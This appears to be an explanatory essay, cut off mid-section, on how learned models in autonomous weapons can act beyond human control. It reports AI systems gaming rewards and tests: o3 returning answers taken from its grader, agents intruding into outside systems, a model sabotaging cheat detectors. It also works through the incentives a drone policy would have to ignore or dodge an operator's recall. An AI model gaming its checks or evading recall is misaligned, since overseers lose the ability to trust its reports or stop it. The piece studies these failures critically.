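# How machine learning can take lethal decisions beyond human control

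## What programming, learning and autonomy mean in a weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades. Sari (2026) gives the best-known example, Phalanx, in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The US Navy developed this radar-guided gun to defend against incoming missiles and aircraft, and it entered service in 1980. It needs no input from an operator to search for a target, fire at it and check whether it was destroyed. Sari writes that states have so far used such systems mostly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. He expects machine learning to extend automated targeting to more kinds of targets and places.

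Machine learning means setting a program's behaviour by adjusting its parameters through data or practice instead of writing out each rule. A weapon that relies on it can do things no programmer wrote an instruction for, and people may then say it has exceeded its programming. That phrase covers at least three situations, two of which can arise in a weapon without machine learning.

### A written rule and a learned model

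A pressure mine follows a single rule. Its designer chooses a weight, say 150 kilograms, and a mechanism that sets off the charge when anything heavier presses on the plate. Anyone can state and check that rule, and if the mine destroys a school bus, it is clear that it did so because the bus was heavy enough. Software can hold thousands of such rules, and each is still a line that one person wrote and another can read.

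Suppose a program receives a photograph and returns a score between 0 and 1 for "this is a tank". Nobody has found a good way to write that rule by hand, because tanks appear from above and from the side, in snow, under nets and half behind barns, and the photograph reaches the program as a grid of brightness values. So engineers write a more general program called a neural network, which turns the grid into a score through a long chain of multiplications and additions with simple cut-offs in between. The numbers it uses to multiply and add are its parameters, and a network may have millions of them. They start out random, so the scores are worthless at first.

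Training sets the parameters. The engineers gather training data, in this case photographs that people have labelled "tank" or "no tank", and choose a loss, a formula that turns each wrong score into a penalty. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the score the network gave the right answer. For a picture of a tank, the loss is about 0.1 if the network returns 0.9 and about 2.3 if it returns 0.1. A training program then works out, for every parameter, whether slightly raising or lowering it would reduce the loss, shifts each one slightly in that direction, and repeats this over the data many times. The result is a learned model, a function that turns inputs such as images or text into outputs such as labels, scores or actions.

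Engineers often use reinforcement learning when the task is to act and there is no correct label to copy. The program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a reward, a number that is higher for results the engineers count as good. Training makes the actions that led to a higher reward more likely. The program thereby learns a rule for which action to take in each situation, which engineers call a policy.

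People specify the network's layout, the labels, the loss and the reward, but training sets the parameters, which determine the score for a given photograph. The parameters are numbers, with no written instruction such as "look for a turret". A weapon can combine a learned model with hand-written code. The model may return 0.93 for "tank", and a hand-written line may then permit firing at anything above 0.9. A person can read the 0.9 threshold as easily as the trigger weight in the mine, but it is harder to tell from the parameters why the model returned 0.93.

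### The steps of a lethal decision

A lethal decision is any step that determines whether force is used against people. Soldiers speak of a "detect-to-engage" sequence or "kill chain", and the Washington think tank CNAS (2021) lists the tasks in it that a machine can take over: acquiring, tracking and identifying possible targets, alerting an operator to them, ranking them, timing the shot, and guiding the munition to the target. A person's role may differ at each step.

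| Step | What happens | Where a person may stand |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A sensor registers a radar echo or a warm shape | Initiates the search by choosing area, hours and sensor; often absent afterwards |
| Identify | A person or a program assigns the object to a class, such as hostile radar or ambulance | Makes the identification, approves the machine's label, or sets the criteria beforehand and is absent |
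| Select | One particular object becomes the target | Chooses or approves; in an autonomous weapon, watches or is absent |
| Engage | The weapon fires or dives | Initiates, approves, watches with a veto, or is absent |
| Abort | The weapon breaks off | Orders it, given a working link and enough time; otherwise only built-in conditions apply |

Harpy, an Israeli munition that attacks air-defence radars, can complete all five steps without a person intervening. *Target Selection by Machines* (Sari, Lieber Institute, 2026) describes how. A crew can launch Harpy into an area without knowing where any radar is. It circles, searches for emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile radars, and dives at the radar if it finds a match. It breaks off if the radar stops emitting. But people decided in advance that an active hostile radar is a lawful target, compiled the library, and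 set how close a match has to be.

Sari rightly concludes that neither identification nor selection is ever wholly automatic, even in a truly autonomous weapon. But the human part in both concerns a class of objects, not the particular object the weapon strikes. In his example, knowing that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

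Three stock phrases describe the human role. With a human in the loop, the weapon does nothing until a person acts. With a human on the loop, the weapon proceeds unless a person steps in. With a human out of the loop, the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without human intervention. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, says that "on" and "out" differ only in degree. A commander can switch off a sentry gun, but while it is on, the gun selects and shoots whatever moves in its sector. Phalanx and Iron Dome, Israel's rocket interceptor, may also let a person intervene, but that person follows events and reacts far more slowly than the machine.

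Usage also varies. *Warfare* classifies on-the-loop weapons as "semi-autonomous", whereas the US Department of Defense counts a weapon that an operator can override as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further input. Phrases such as "in the loop" also mean little unless the reader knows which step they refer to. The person who launches Harpy, for example, is in the loop at launch but not when the weapon selects a target.

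### Autonomy and learning are separate properties

Harpy is autonomous, but it chooses a radar by consulting a stored library, which requires no learning. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) points out that the usual definitions include even purely mechanical devices, such as landmines, because the only criterion is whether the device picks and strikes its target without a person.

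A weapon system can also use learning without being autonomous. Suppose a learned model ranks satellite photographs by how likely they are to show a rocket launcher, an officer studies the top ten and picks one, and a gun crew fires an ordinary shell at it. The model is a decision-support system, which is software that proposes or ranks targets or courses of action for a human to approve. Sari distinguishes such systems from autonomous weapons because they inform a decision and apply no force themselves. The definition does not settle whether the officer really makes the decision.

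Some weapons combine the two, such as SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli firm Rafael. Its recognition mode learns the features of target types before a strike, then compares them with images from the bomb's camera. According to the Lieber Institute, humans and the machine divide the work as they do in Harpy, but the machine does more of it because it uses learned visual features as proxies for the features that matter in law.

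Engineers normally finish training a model before they hand it over, so its parameters stay fixed in the field. Lundgren and Wood argue that a weapon that kept learning in service could almost certainly not undergo the tests that a lawful weapon needs. They therefore object to definitions of "autonomous" that require such learning, because those definitions settle the legal argument in advance. Their main example is a 2022 definition by the scholars Taddeo and Blanchard. Their objection is a little strong, since that definition allows a system to change its own rules but does not require it to. Fixing the parameters also does not remove the difficulty, because the model still uses a rule that nobody wrote to score photographs unlike any in its training.

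### Two official definitions

Under the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 of January 2023, a weapon system is autonomous if, after activation, it can choose and attack targets with no "further intervention by an operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch use much the same idea. Lundgren and Wood find this definition too broad for most purposes, since it covers missile interceptors that navies have run for decades and, at a stretch, a chatbot that picks out foreign users online and sends them propaganda. A narrow definition has its own dangers. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons.

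The other definition comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980, whose 128 parties discuss autonomous weapons and decide by consensus. Their group of governmental experts adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. The report contains a working characterisation of a *lethal* autonomous weapon system. As Lundgren and Wood quote it, such a system can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life", without intervention by its human operator. The expert group added the words about loss of life after June 2026. The sentence lacked them in that month's version and in the group's December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025).

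The US and CCW definitions can classify the same device differently. A sentry device beside an ammunition depot might find intruders on foot, choose among them and drive them off with a glaring light too weak to injure anyone, all without an operator. It would be an autonomous weapon system under the US definition because it selects and engages targets, but not a lethal one under the CCW definition because it cannot kill. If the owner added a machine gun, both definitions would cover it.

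They would cover it even if the owner meant the gun only for warning shots. Hours before the adoption, the chair put on record that the group understood the paragraph to apply according to what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Lundgren and Wood complain that this broad reading can include a weapon designed purely against objects, since debris from an interception may fall on a town. The chair also explained that a system falls outside the category if officers have themselves picked out the particular formation it attacks, but inside if they name a class of targets and the system finds the members.

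US doctrine relies more on purpose to define the neighbouring category, semi-autonomous weapons. The directive, as quoted by Sari, defines such a weapon as one "intended to only engage" targets or target groups that an operator has selected. Neither text is a treaty. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 the CCW's parties gave themselves two years to develop an instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding one.

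### Three senses of "exceeding its programming"

In the first sense, a weapon goes beyond its programming when it does something that nobody wrote into its code. Learned models normally work this way. For example, the tank-spotting network might find a tank under a net from a pattern of shadows that no engineer listed. This is not a fault, and the engineers would welcome it. But it means that nobody can work out from the code what the weapon will do before it is in use, as anyone can with the mine.

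Whether anyone wanted a weapon's conduct is a separate question, judged against people's intentions rather than the code. The mine under the school bus followed its rule exactly, but nobody wanted the result. Its designer could have foreseen that result from the rule alone, whereas engineers who train a network have to discover most such results by trying it out.

A weapon may also act in a way that nobody can stop in time. Whether someone can stop it depends on how fast it acts and whether they have a radio link to it. Phalanx may do exactly what its designers programmed and its captain wants, and still finish firing before a sailor could intervene. This is harmless when the target is a hostile missile, but if it is a friendly aircraft, the crew may be too late to switch the system off.

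None of this requires consciousness, malice or rebellion. *Warfare* notes that no existing machine has anything like moral agency, and that today's weapons remain tools used by their operators. A mine that blows up a bus does so without intent, and a network does the same arithmetic whether its score is right or wrong.

Each case weakens human control, the ability of responsible people to understand, foresee, direct and stop a system's use of force in time. Behaviour that nobody explicitly programmed is harder to understand and foresee, unwanted behaviour means that someone's direction of the system failed, and people can stop an attack only if they have enough time. The worst cases combine all three problems. Suppose that a drone is circling over a road while the enemy jams its radio. Its learned model gives an ambulance a score of 0.93 for "armoured carrier", above the attack threshold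 of 0.9. An operator with a clear picture, a working link and half a minute could have called off the attack.

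## How learning produces conduct that nobody wrote

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people can lose control of a machine because they are slow. He conceded that people can perhaps eventually understand any machine they build, but they may need much longer than the machine needs to finish its task, in which case their criticism comes too late. An off switch is not enough, because someone also has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because his body sends him no signals about its position.

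Wiener thought that learning made this worse. His main example was a draughts (checkers) program by Arthur Samuel of IBM, which could beat Samuel after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Wiener thought it likely that learning machines would one day help decide when to start a nuclear war. Nobody could train such a machine on real wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, and weapons would change before the experience had accumulated, so its makers would have to use war games. If the rules for victory in the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the country's survival to win on points.

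Samuel replied in *Science* that September. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer specified (Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the passage with some cuts). He did not change his mind, calling the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) and judging Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981).

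### What the draughts program shows

Samuel had described the program a year before the exchange, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). It looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a weighted sum of features such as mobility or control of the centre. Samuel supplied 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time and set their weights itself. After each move, it compared its earlier score for a position with the score it got by looking further ahead, then adjusted the weights to bring the two closer together.

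Samuel kept one feature, the advantage in pieces, out of the learning process because it defined the task. He noted that if he had reversed its sign, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" draughts, in which a player tries to lose pieces. Practice could not change the aim he had set for the program.

But Samuel did not choose the other weights. During the first 28 games, at least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point. Two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed, so the program now counted against a position what it had once counted in its favour. Bad play by opponents also frequently misled the program. The result therefore depended partly on games that Samuel had not written. The code and the games together produced everything in that result, but nobody could have said in advance what it would be.

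Wiener also overstated the loss of control. He wrote that programs like Samuel's escape from the completely effective control of their makers, yet Samuel could stop his program, restore earlier settings by hand and confine it to draughts. A program can outplay its maker without escaping his control. Samuel's program also had odd gaps in its play, and after those 28 games it still could not win an ending with two kings against one in a double corner.

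Wiener's warning about war games holds up against this criticism because it does not require a machine to have a will. It even follows from Samuel's position, since if a machine's intentions are the ones its programmer specified, a mistake in the specification becomes a mistake in the machine's conduct. Wiener attributed much of the danger to people, and told U.S. News & World Report, in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, that it was "essentially intellectual laziness". The two men's real disagreement was about Samuel's "subsidiary" intentions, and whether what a machine learns in training always follows from what its programmer specified. Modern training methods make it possible to examine this question in detail.

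### What training optimises

Engineers who train a model on labelled examples usually minimise its average loss:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, x_i is the i-th example, y_i is its correct label, f_θ(x_i) is the model's output for that example, and ℓ is the loss, which the formula averages over all n examples. Suppose there are three photographs and the model gives the correct labels scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. With the negative logarithm as the loss, the three losses are about 0.11, 0.22 and 2.30, and the average is 0.88. After some steps of training, the scores might be 0.85, 0.8 and 0.3, which gives an average of 0.53. The model now does slightly worse on the first photograph, which can happen because only the average counts in training.

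In reinforcement learning engineers maximise expected reward instead:

J(θ) = E[r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T]

The policy acts for T steps, r_t is the reward at step t, and E is the average over everything that might happen, including the policy's own random choices. A common method lets the policy play many rounds and adds up the reward in each. It then makes the actions from better-than-average rounds more probable and the actions from worse rounds less probable. This takes many repetitions because a good result does not show which action caused it. Samuel met the same difficulty in 1959, when his program gave credit to positions that allowed a spectacular move but too little credit to the quiet moves that had prepared it.

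Neither formula has a term for cases that training did not include. Suppose the training data consist of three pairs of numbers, in which 1 goes with 1, 2 with 2, and 3 with 3. The rule f(x) = x fits them, and so does g(x) = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), because the added product is zero at 1, 2 and 3. Both rules have zero loss, so no amount of further training on these three pairs could separate them. But at x = 4, f gives 4 and g gives 10, and at x = 10, f gives 10 and g gives 514.

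Reinforcement learning has the same gap. If the simulator never produces a situation, the policy's conduct there doesn't affect the average reward. The policy will still act in that situation, because its parameters produce an action for any input. Which action it takes depends on how engineers built the network, its parameters' starting values, and which of the many high-scoring solutions the training method reaches first.

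The behaviour a model learns is often sensible. Engineers use machine learning because models can generalise, which means handling cases that were not in their training. They can estimate how well a model does this by holding back some examples and testing it on them. The estimate holds for new cases of the same kind, but it can fail under distribution shift, when the conditions of use differ from those of training. A change of season may be enough to cause errors in recognising targets, and an enemy has a strong incentive to create unfamiliar conditions on purpose.

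### Frozen models and models that keep learning

Samuel's program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move. Beta kept the same weights for a whole game and received Alpha's only if Alpha had done better. In later tests, Samuel required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta received its weights, so that one lucky game could not pass on a bad set. To measure Alpha's strength, he temporarily switched off its learning.

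Engineers still choose between freezing a model before use and letting it keep learning in the field. With a frozen model, a soldier uses the same function that a tester used a year earlier, and the same input leads to the same output or the same set of probabilities. But a frozen model can't adjust when conditions change. A model that keeps learning can, but Lundgren and Wood thought this kind almost impossible to test properly. An enemy could also cause it to learn the wrong behavior. Samuel's opponents misled his program without trying to, and he had to reduce the size of some of its adjustments to protect it.

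Armed forces can combine the two by collecting data in the field, training a new version at a base and replacing the old one after tests, much as Beta received Alpha's weights. Conduct can still change while the parameters are frozen. A language model responds to all the text in its input, which may include notes it wrote an hour ago, so an agent built on one can behave differently at the end of a long task than at the start.

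### Unexpected moves in Go and in the air

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, played the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to many expert commentators. DeepMind had first trained AlphaGo's network on human games, and the network estimated the chance that a human would play the move at about one in 10,000. DeepMind had then let the program play against itself, and this practice had led it to rate the move highly. AlphaGo won the game. The move was surprising and nobody had written it, but it served the aim DeepMind intended, which was to win.

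Lee found a surprising move of his own in the fourth game, his 78th. AlphaGo misjudged the resulting position, played several poor moves and lost. Later Go programs became far stronger than any human but still misjudged some positions. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, one of the best programs, with a plan that other software had found by searching for KataGo's weaknesses. He slowly surrounded a group of stones in a way that strong players almost never attempt and any decent human opponent would have noticed.

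Air forces have since used the same methods for combat flying. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight trials, in which learned policies flew simulated F-16 fighters armed only with guns. The winning policy, from a small American company called Heron Systems, beat an experienced Air Force pilot five fights to none. It relied heavily on head-on gun attacks, which the Air Force forbids in training because the aircraft may collide. The contest allowed these attacks, and a collision in the simulation put no one at risk. The software also received exact data on its opponent's position, which no real pilot has.

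DARPA and the Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software could fly it. Learned policies first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 they flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and, according to DARPA, never had to take over in those fights. The agency also reported more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, so the policy that flew had been shaped by a great deal of human correction. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing let a learned system direct a Gripen E fighter in exercises at longer range, again with a pilot aboard. These flights show that learned policies can fly demanding manoeuvres outside a simulator, but not how anyone could show that they are reliable enough for combat, where nobody is ready to take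 the controls.

### A high score for the wrong result

Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not want. The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the others. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how OpenAI researchers trained a policy to maximise these points, assuming that they would reflect the aim of finishing.

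The policy steered the boat into a lagoon, where it kept circling and knocking over the same three targets just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but the policy still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. Training had worked as it should, since the policy had found a way to get more points than the normal course offered.

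The machine did what its programmers specified, as Samuel said machines do, but the specification was wrong, as Wiener had warned it could be. Wiener wrote that people must be sure they have given a machine the purpose "which we really desire", and the researchers at OpenAI were mistakenly sure of it. Because this was a game on a screen, anyone who watched for ten seconds could see that the boat was on fire, but someone who read only the score would have concluded that the policy raced better than people.

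Samuel had noted a similar risk in his own program, but only in a footnote. The program learned by making its score for a position agree with its score a few moves later. Scoring positions by the number of squares on the board would have satisfied this perfectly, because that number never changes, but it would have had nothing to do with good play. Samuel prevented this by forcing the program to include the advantage in pieces in every score.

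A better reward would have fixed the boat race, but *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that enough care would fix every case. The paper compares a true reward, which expresses what people want, with a proxy, which is what they can measure. It calls the pair unhackable if a change of policy that raises the expected proxy can never lower the expected true reward. Apart from the trivial case in which both rewards rank all policies identically, when a policy may choose its actions with any probabilities, the pair can be unhackable only if one of the rewards is constant.

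In the boat race, for example, suppose finishing earns 100 points and circling the lagoon earns 120, but the owner values only finishing. A policy that finishes nine times in ten averages 102 points, and one that finishes five times in ten averages 110. Circling more often raises the score and lowers what the owner gets. The theorem proves that almost any proxy has such a conflict somewhere, but not that training will find it. The paper also shows that non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist if the choice is limited to a finite set of policies, so restricting what a policy can do may work where perfecting the reward does not.

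OpenAI's researchers suggested several remedies. A policy could learn from demonstrations by people, who would finish the race, from people's ratings of its behaviour during training, or from many similar games that show the usual goal of a race. But they warned that if many racing games punish driving off the road only slightly, a policy trained on them may treat it as a minor matter even where it is serious.

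In the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) defines reward hacking by reference to ordinary behaviour. In ordinary play, scoring points and finishing go together well enough, and reward hacking starts when pursuing points takes a policy outside that range. Laidlaw therefore rewards the proxy while keeping the policy close to a reference behaviour, and reports better results than existing methods in realistic tasks. Keeping a policy close to human play would have prevented the circling in the lagoon, but it would probably also have prevented AlphaGo's 37th move.

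Current models still do this. METR, a Californian organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 had repeatedly cheated on programming tasks. In one task, o3 was supposed to write a faster program, but instead it found the correct answer already computed by the grading software and returned that. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their own agents had gone beyond the limits of tests and intruded into outside organisations' systems. None of these models controlled a weapon, and the coding cases mostly came from tasks with a visible score to beat. But they were among the most capable models of their time, so greater ability had not removed the problem and may have made it worse in one respect, since a more capable model can find more ways to score.

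### The right reward and the wrong aim

The boat's designers chose the wrong reward, but Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that a policy can also learn the wrong aim from the right reward. In goal misgeneralisation, the policy remains competent in new conditions but pursues an aim that matched the intended one only during training. This differs from ordinary incompetence, in which new conditions confuse the policy and it gets stuck or wanders about.

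Their main experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, worth 10, so the reward matched what the designers wanted. The computer-generated training levels varied widely, but the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. The policy learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers placed the coin at random in new levels, the policy still avoided the enemies and obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

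"Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, like the two rules that agree at 1, 2 and 3. Langosco and colleagues suggest that a policy tends to pick up whichever aim is easier to learn, and going right doesn't require recognizing a coin. They also considered whether the policy was heading for the tall wall that had always been next to the coin, but further tests supported "go right". A second part of the agent, which estimated future reward during training, was trained together with the policy on the same reward but learned a different stand-in for the coin, based on location.

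Langosco and colleagues define what it means for a policy to have an aim without assuming anything like a mind. They compare two probabilities of the observed conduct, one assuming that the policy is maximising some reward and the other assuming that it is an arbitrary mechanism. If the first probability is higher and the intended reward is low, they count the case as goal misgeneralisation. Nobody can calculate these probabilities for most systems, and the researchers did so only in a small grid world. In CoinRun, they inferred the aim from what the policy did.

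The success rate alone would have hidden the failure. In a repetition of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels and found that it still got the coin in 59 per cent of the test levels. An agent that ignored the coin completely would have got it in 55.5 per cent of them, because the coin often lay on the way. Even the difference of 3.5 percentage points may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

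More varied training helped a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the policy pursued it far more often in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, reports that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the policy to find coins anywhere. But this worked less well in a maze, where a simulated mouse had learned to run to the upper right corner because the cheese was always there. Langosco and colleagues spread the cheese over a growing area around that corner, and the policy kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large. There is no known rule for how much variety is enough. Designers also have to think of the right kind of variety, and the original CoinRun levels varied in many ways but not in the coin's position.

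Continued learning is another possible remedy. *CoinRun* also tested an agent that kept learning in the new levels without any reward, and it went back for the coin where the standard agent stayed stuck. A weapon that kept learning, however, would no longer use the fixed model that testers had examined.

These experiments count against Samuel's claim about subsidiary intentions. The programmers specified the coin as the goal, and no rule they wrote turned that goal into going right. Samuel could reply that they also supplied the training levels, from which the policy learned to go right. He would be correct, and responsibility would stay with people, as he wanted. But he would have to give up the idea that a machine's aims can be read from the instructions its makers meant to give.

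Anthropic published a related result for language models in November 2025. Its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on programming tasks where cheating earned a full reward. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to those tasks, for example by trying to sabotage software for detecting cheats. When the researchers instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated just as readily, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The researchers had deliberately made cheating easy, so the experiment does not establish how often such misbehaviour arises in ordinary training.

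### The drone that attacked its operator

In 2023 a story spread that seemed to show the same thing happening in a weapon. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, head of AI testing and operations at the US Air Force, had described a simulated test at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's summary, quoted in Willison (2023), a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human gave the final permission. Training had rewarded the drone for destroying sites, so it reportedly treated refusals as obstacles to its mission and attacked the operator.

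No such test took place. On 2 June the society added a correction, which appears in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators*. Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and said the story was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, he added that the Air Force had never run the experiment and did not need to run it to see that "this is a plausible outcome". The story is therefore not evidence of what any drone has done, but we can still work out the incentive it describes.

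Suppose that destroying a target earns a policy 10 points, and that an operator recalls the drone with probability q. A policy that always obeys gets the 10 points only when no recall comes, so it earns 10(1 − q) on average. A policy that ignores recalls always destroys the target, but pays a penalty P whenever it has ignored one, so it earns 10 − qP. Obeying is better if

10(1 − q) > 10 − qP

which simplifies to P > 10 for any q above zero. With a recall in one mission out of ten, the averages are as follows.

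| Penalty P for ignoring a recall | Obey | Ignore | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10 | Ignoring |
| 5 | 9 | 9.5 | Ignoring |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | Neither |
| 15 | 9 | 8.5 | Obeying |

With no penalty for ignoring the operator, the policy loses 10 points each time it obeys a recall, so training will push it towards ignoring the operator, with no hostility involved. A designer who recognises the problem but sets the penalty at 5 still gets the wrong result, because ignoring a recall scores 5 points more than obeying it.

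The threshold does not depend on q, but q does affect how strongly training favors obeying. The advantage of obeying is q(P − 10). With a penalty of 15, this is half a point if recalls come in one mission out of ten, and 0.005 points if they come in one out of a thousand. At the lower rate, the policy would meet about one recall in 1,000 practice missions and might learn almost nothing from it. Designers can make recalls more frequent in training than they expect in use, but this makes training differ from use.

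A large penalty also leaves a loophole. A policy that keeps the recall from arriving, perhaps by flying behind a hill where the radio fails, earns the full 10 points without a penalty, which is more than it would earn by obeying, however large P is. The designer could close this loophole by also awarding 10 points for an obeyed recall, so that the policy gains nothing by avoiding one. If the award were higher than 10, however, the policy would gain by provoking recalls.

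Hamilton's scenario needs more than a badly chosen reward. The simulator would have to include the operator as something the drone could attack, and the policy would have to try this during training and score higher as a result. The drone would also have to be free to fire unless the operator vetoed the shot. If it needed a human's permission for each shot, killing the human would leave it unable to fire and earn points.

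Even a well-chosen penalty shapes conduct only for recalls that resemble those in training. Suppose that every practice recall came as a clear signal from one ground station, at least a minute before the attack. The policy might have learned to obey all recalls, or only to turn back when that station sends that signal early enough. Both behaviors would have earned the same reward in every practice mission. But if another unit sent the recall over a poor link ten seconds before impact, a policy that had learned only the second would not recognize it as a reason to turn back. Engineers can avoid relying on what the policy has learned by adding a hand-written rule that blocks the weapon unless fresh permission has arrived. But this rule requires a working link, and armed forces want autonomous weapons partly for places where the enemy jams communications.

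## How a learned system decides what is a target

When jamming cuts the link to a weapon, only the weapon's own software can determine whether the object ahead is a target. Engineers call this task automatic target recognition. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study based on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officers, divides the task into three steps. The software detects something of interest, classifies it as a vehicle, person or structure, and tracks it as it moves. An autonomous weapon adds a fourth step, deciding whether to fire. Learned models can do the first three steps, and a hand-written threshold may determine the fourth.

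### From the image to the trigger

Suppose a drone flies along a road with a camera that takes pictures of 1,280 by 720 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so the program receives each picture as about 2.8 million numbers. A first model searches them and draws boxes around regions that may contain an object. A second model turns the contents of each box into features, which are numbers that rise or fall with particular patterns in the image. In the early layers of the network, these patterns are edges and patches of colour. Later layers combine them into patterns that may resemble a wheel, a gun barrel, or nothing that people have a word for.

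The last layer combines the features into one raw score for each class. A standard formula, the softmax, then converts the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Here z_k is the raw score for class k, and the sum runs over all the classes. If the raw scores are 5 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "background", the tank gets about 0.94 and the other two share the rest. Although the results look like probabilities, the formula only divides a total of 1 among the classes that engineers listed. If "ambulance" is not on the list, an ambulance is still scored as some mixture of tank, truck and background. A score of 0.94 means that the object resembles a tank much more than it resembles the other listed classes, and even an object unlike anything in the training data can score that high.

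The program then compares this score with the firing threshold. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, an article based on more than a dozen interviews, describes a drone that locks on and dives after its models return a match with enemy hardware high enough to trip this threshold. During the dive, a tracker searches each new picture for the patch most like the one it was following, and the flight controls keep that patch in the centre. A simple tracker does not classify the object again. A designer can require a high score in ten pictures in a row before the drone locks on. This filters out momentary high scores, but a tractor that scores as a tank in one picture will probably do so in the next nine.

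A drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Jack", told Euromaidan Press that detection becomes unreliable when a target is so far away that it covers only a few pixels, so good optics can matter as much as good software. Good optics are expensive, and few armies want to put them on drones that are destroyed on their first mission.

### Where the firing threshold comes from

Let p be the probability that the object is a lawful target. Let C_false stand for the harm of striking something that is not one, and C_miss for the harm of letting a lawful target go. Firing then costs (1 − p) × C_false on average, and holding fire costs p × C_miss. Firing is the better choice only if

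(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The threshold for p depends only on the ratio of the two harms. If a wrongful strike is judged as harmful as 20 missed targets, p must exceed 20/21, or about 0.95.

| One wrongful strike weighs as much as | Fire only if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 missed target | 0.50 |
| 4 missed targets | 0.80 |
| 9 missed targets | 0.90 |
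| 20 missed targets | 0.95 |
| 100 missed targets | 0.99 |

The table can also be read from right to left. Anyone who sets a threshold t has in effect chosen a ratio of t/(1 − t), so setting a weapon to fire at anything above 0.9 means counting one wrongful strike as equal to nine missed targets. The weapon will behave the same way even if its engineers chose 0.9 because it gave a tolerable number of false alarms in a trial, without thinking about any ratio.

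Data can help to estimate p, but not the ratio, which is a moral judgement about whose deaths to risk. A rocket launcher that escapes may kill people in a town that evening, so people may die whether or not the system fires. The officer who defends the town and the family who live beside the road would probably choose different ratios. It is also unclear who should choose. The manufacturer may supply a default, a defence ministry may insist on another ratio, and a commander may change it for one mission if the software allows.

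Some makers refuse to set any score at which a weapon would fire automatically. Vadym's company, DevDroid, builds remotely controlled machine guns that detect and track people but have no automatic shooting option. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, he explains that Ukrainian and Russian soldiers may be wearing the same uniform, and he fears that the gun would fire on its own side.

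The formula treats all mistakes as equal, although killing the passengers of a bus is far worse than wasting a drone on an inflatable tank. It also ignores the option of flying closer and looking again. The law of armed conflict involves more than weighing consequences. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, for example, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. A score above the threshold can therefore be at most one of the conditions for a lawful strike.

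### Why most alarms can be false

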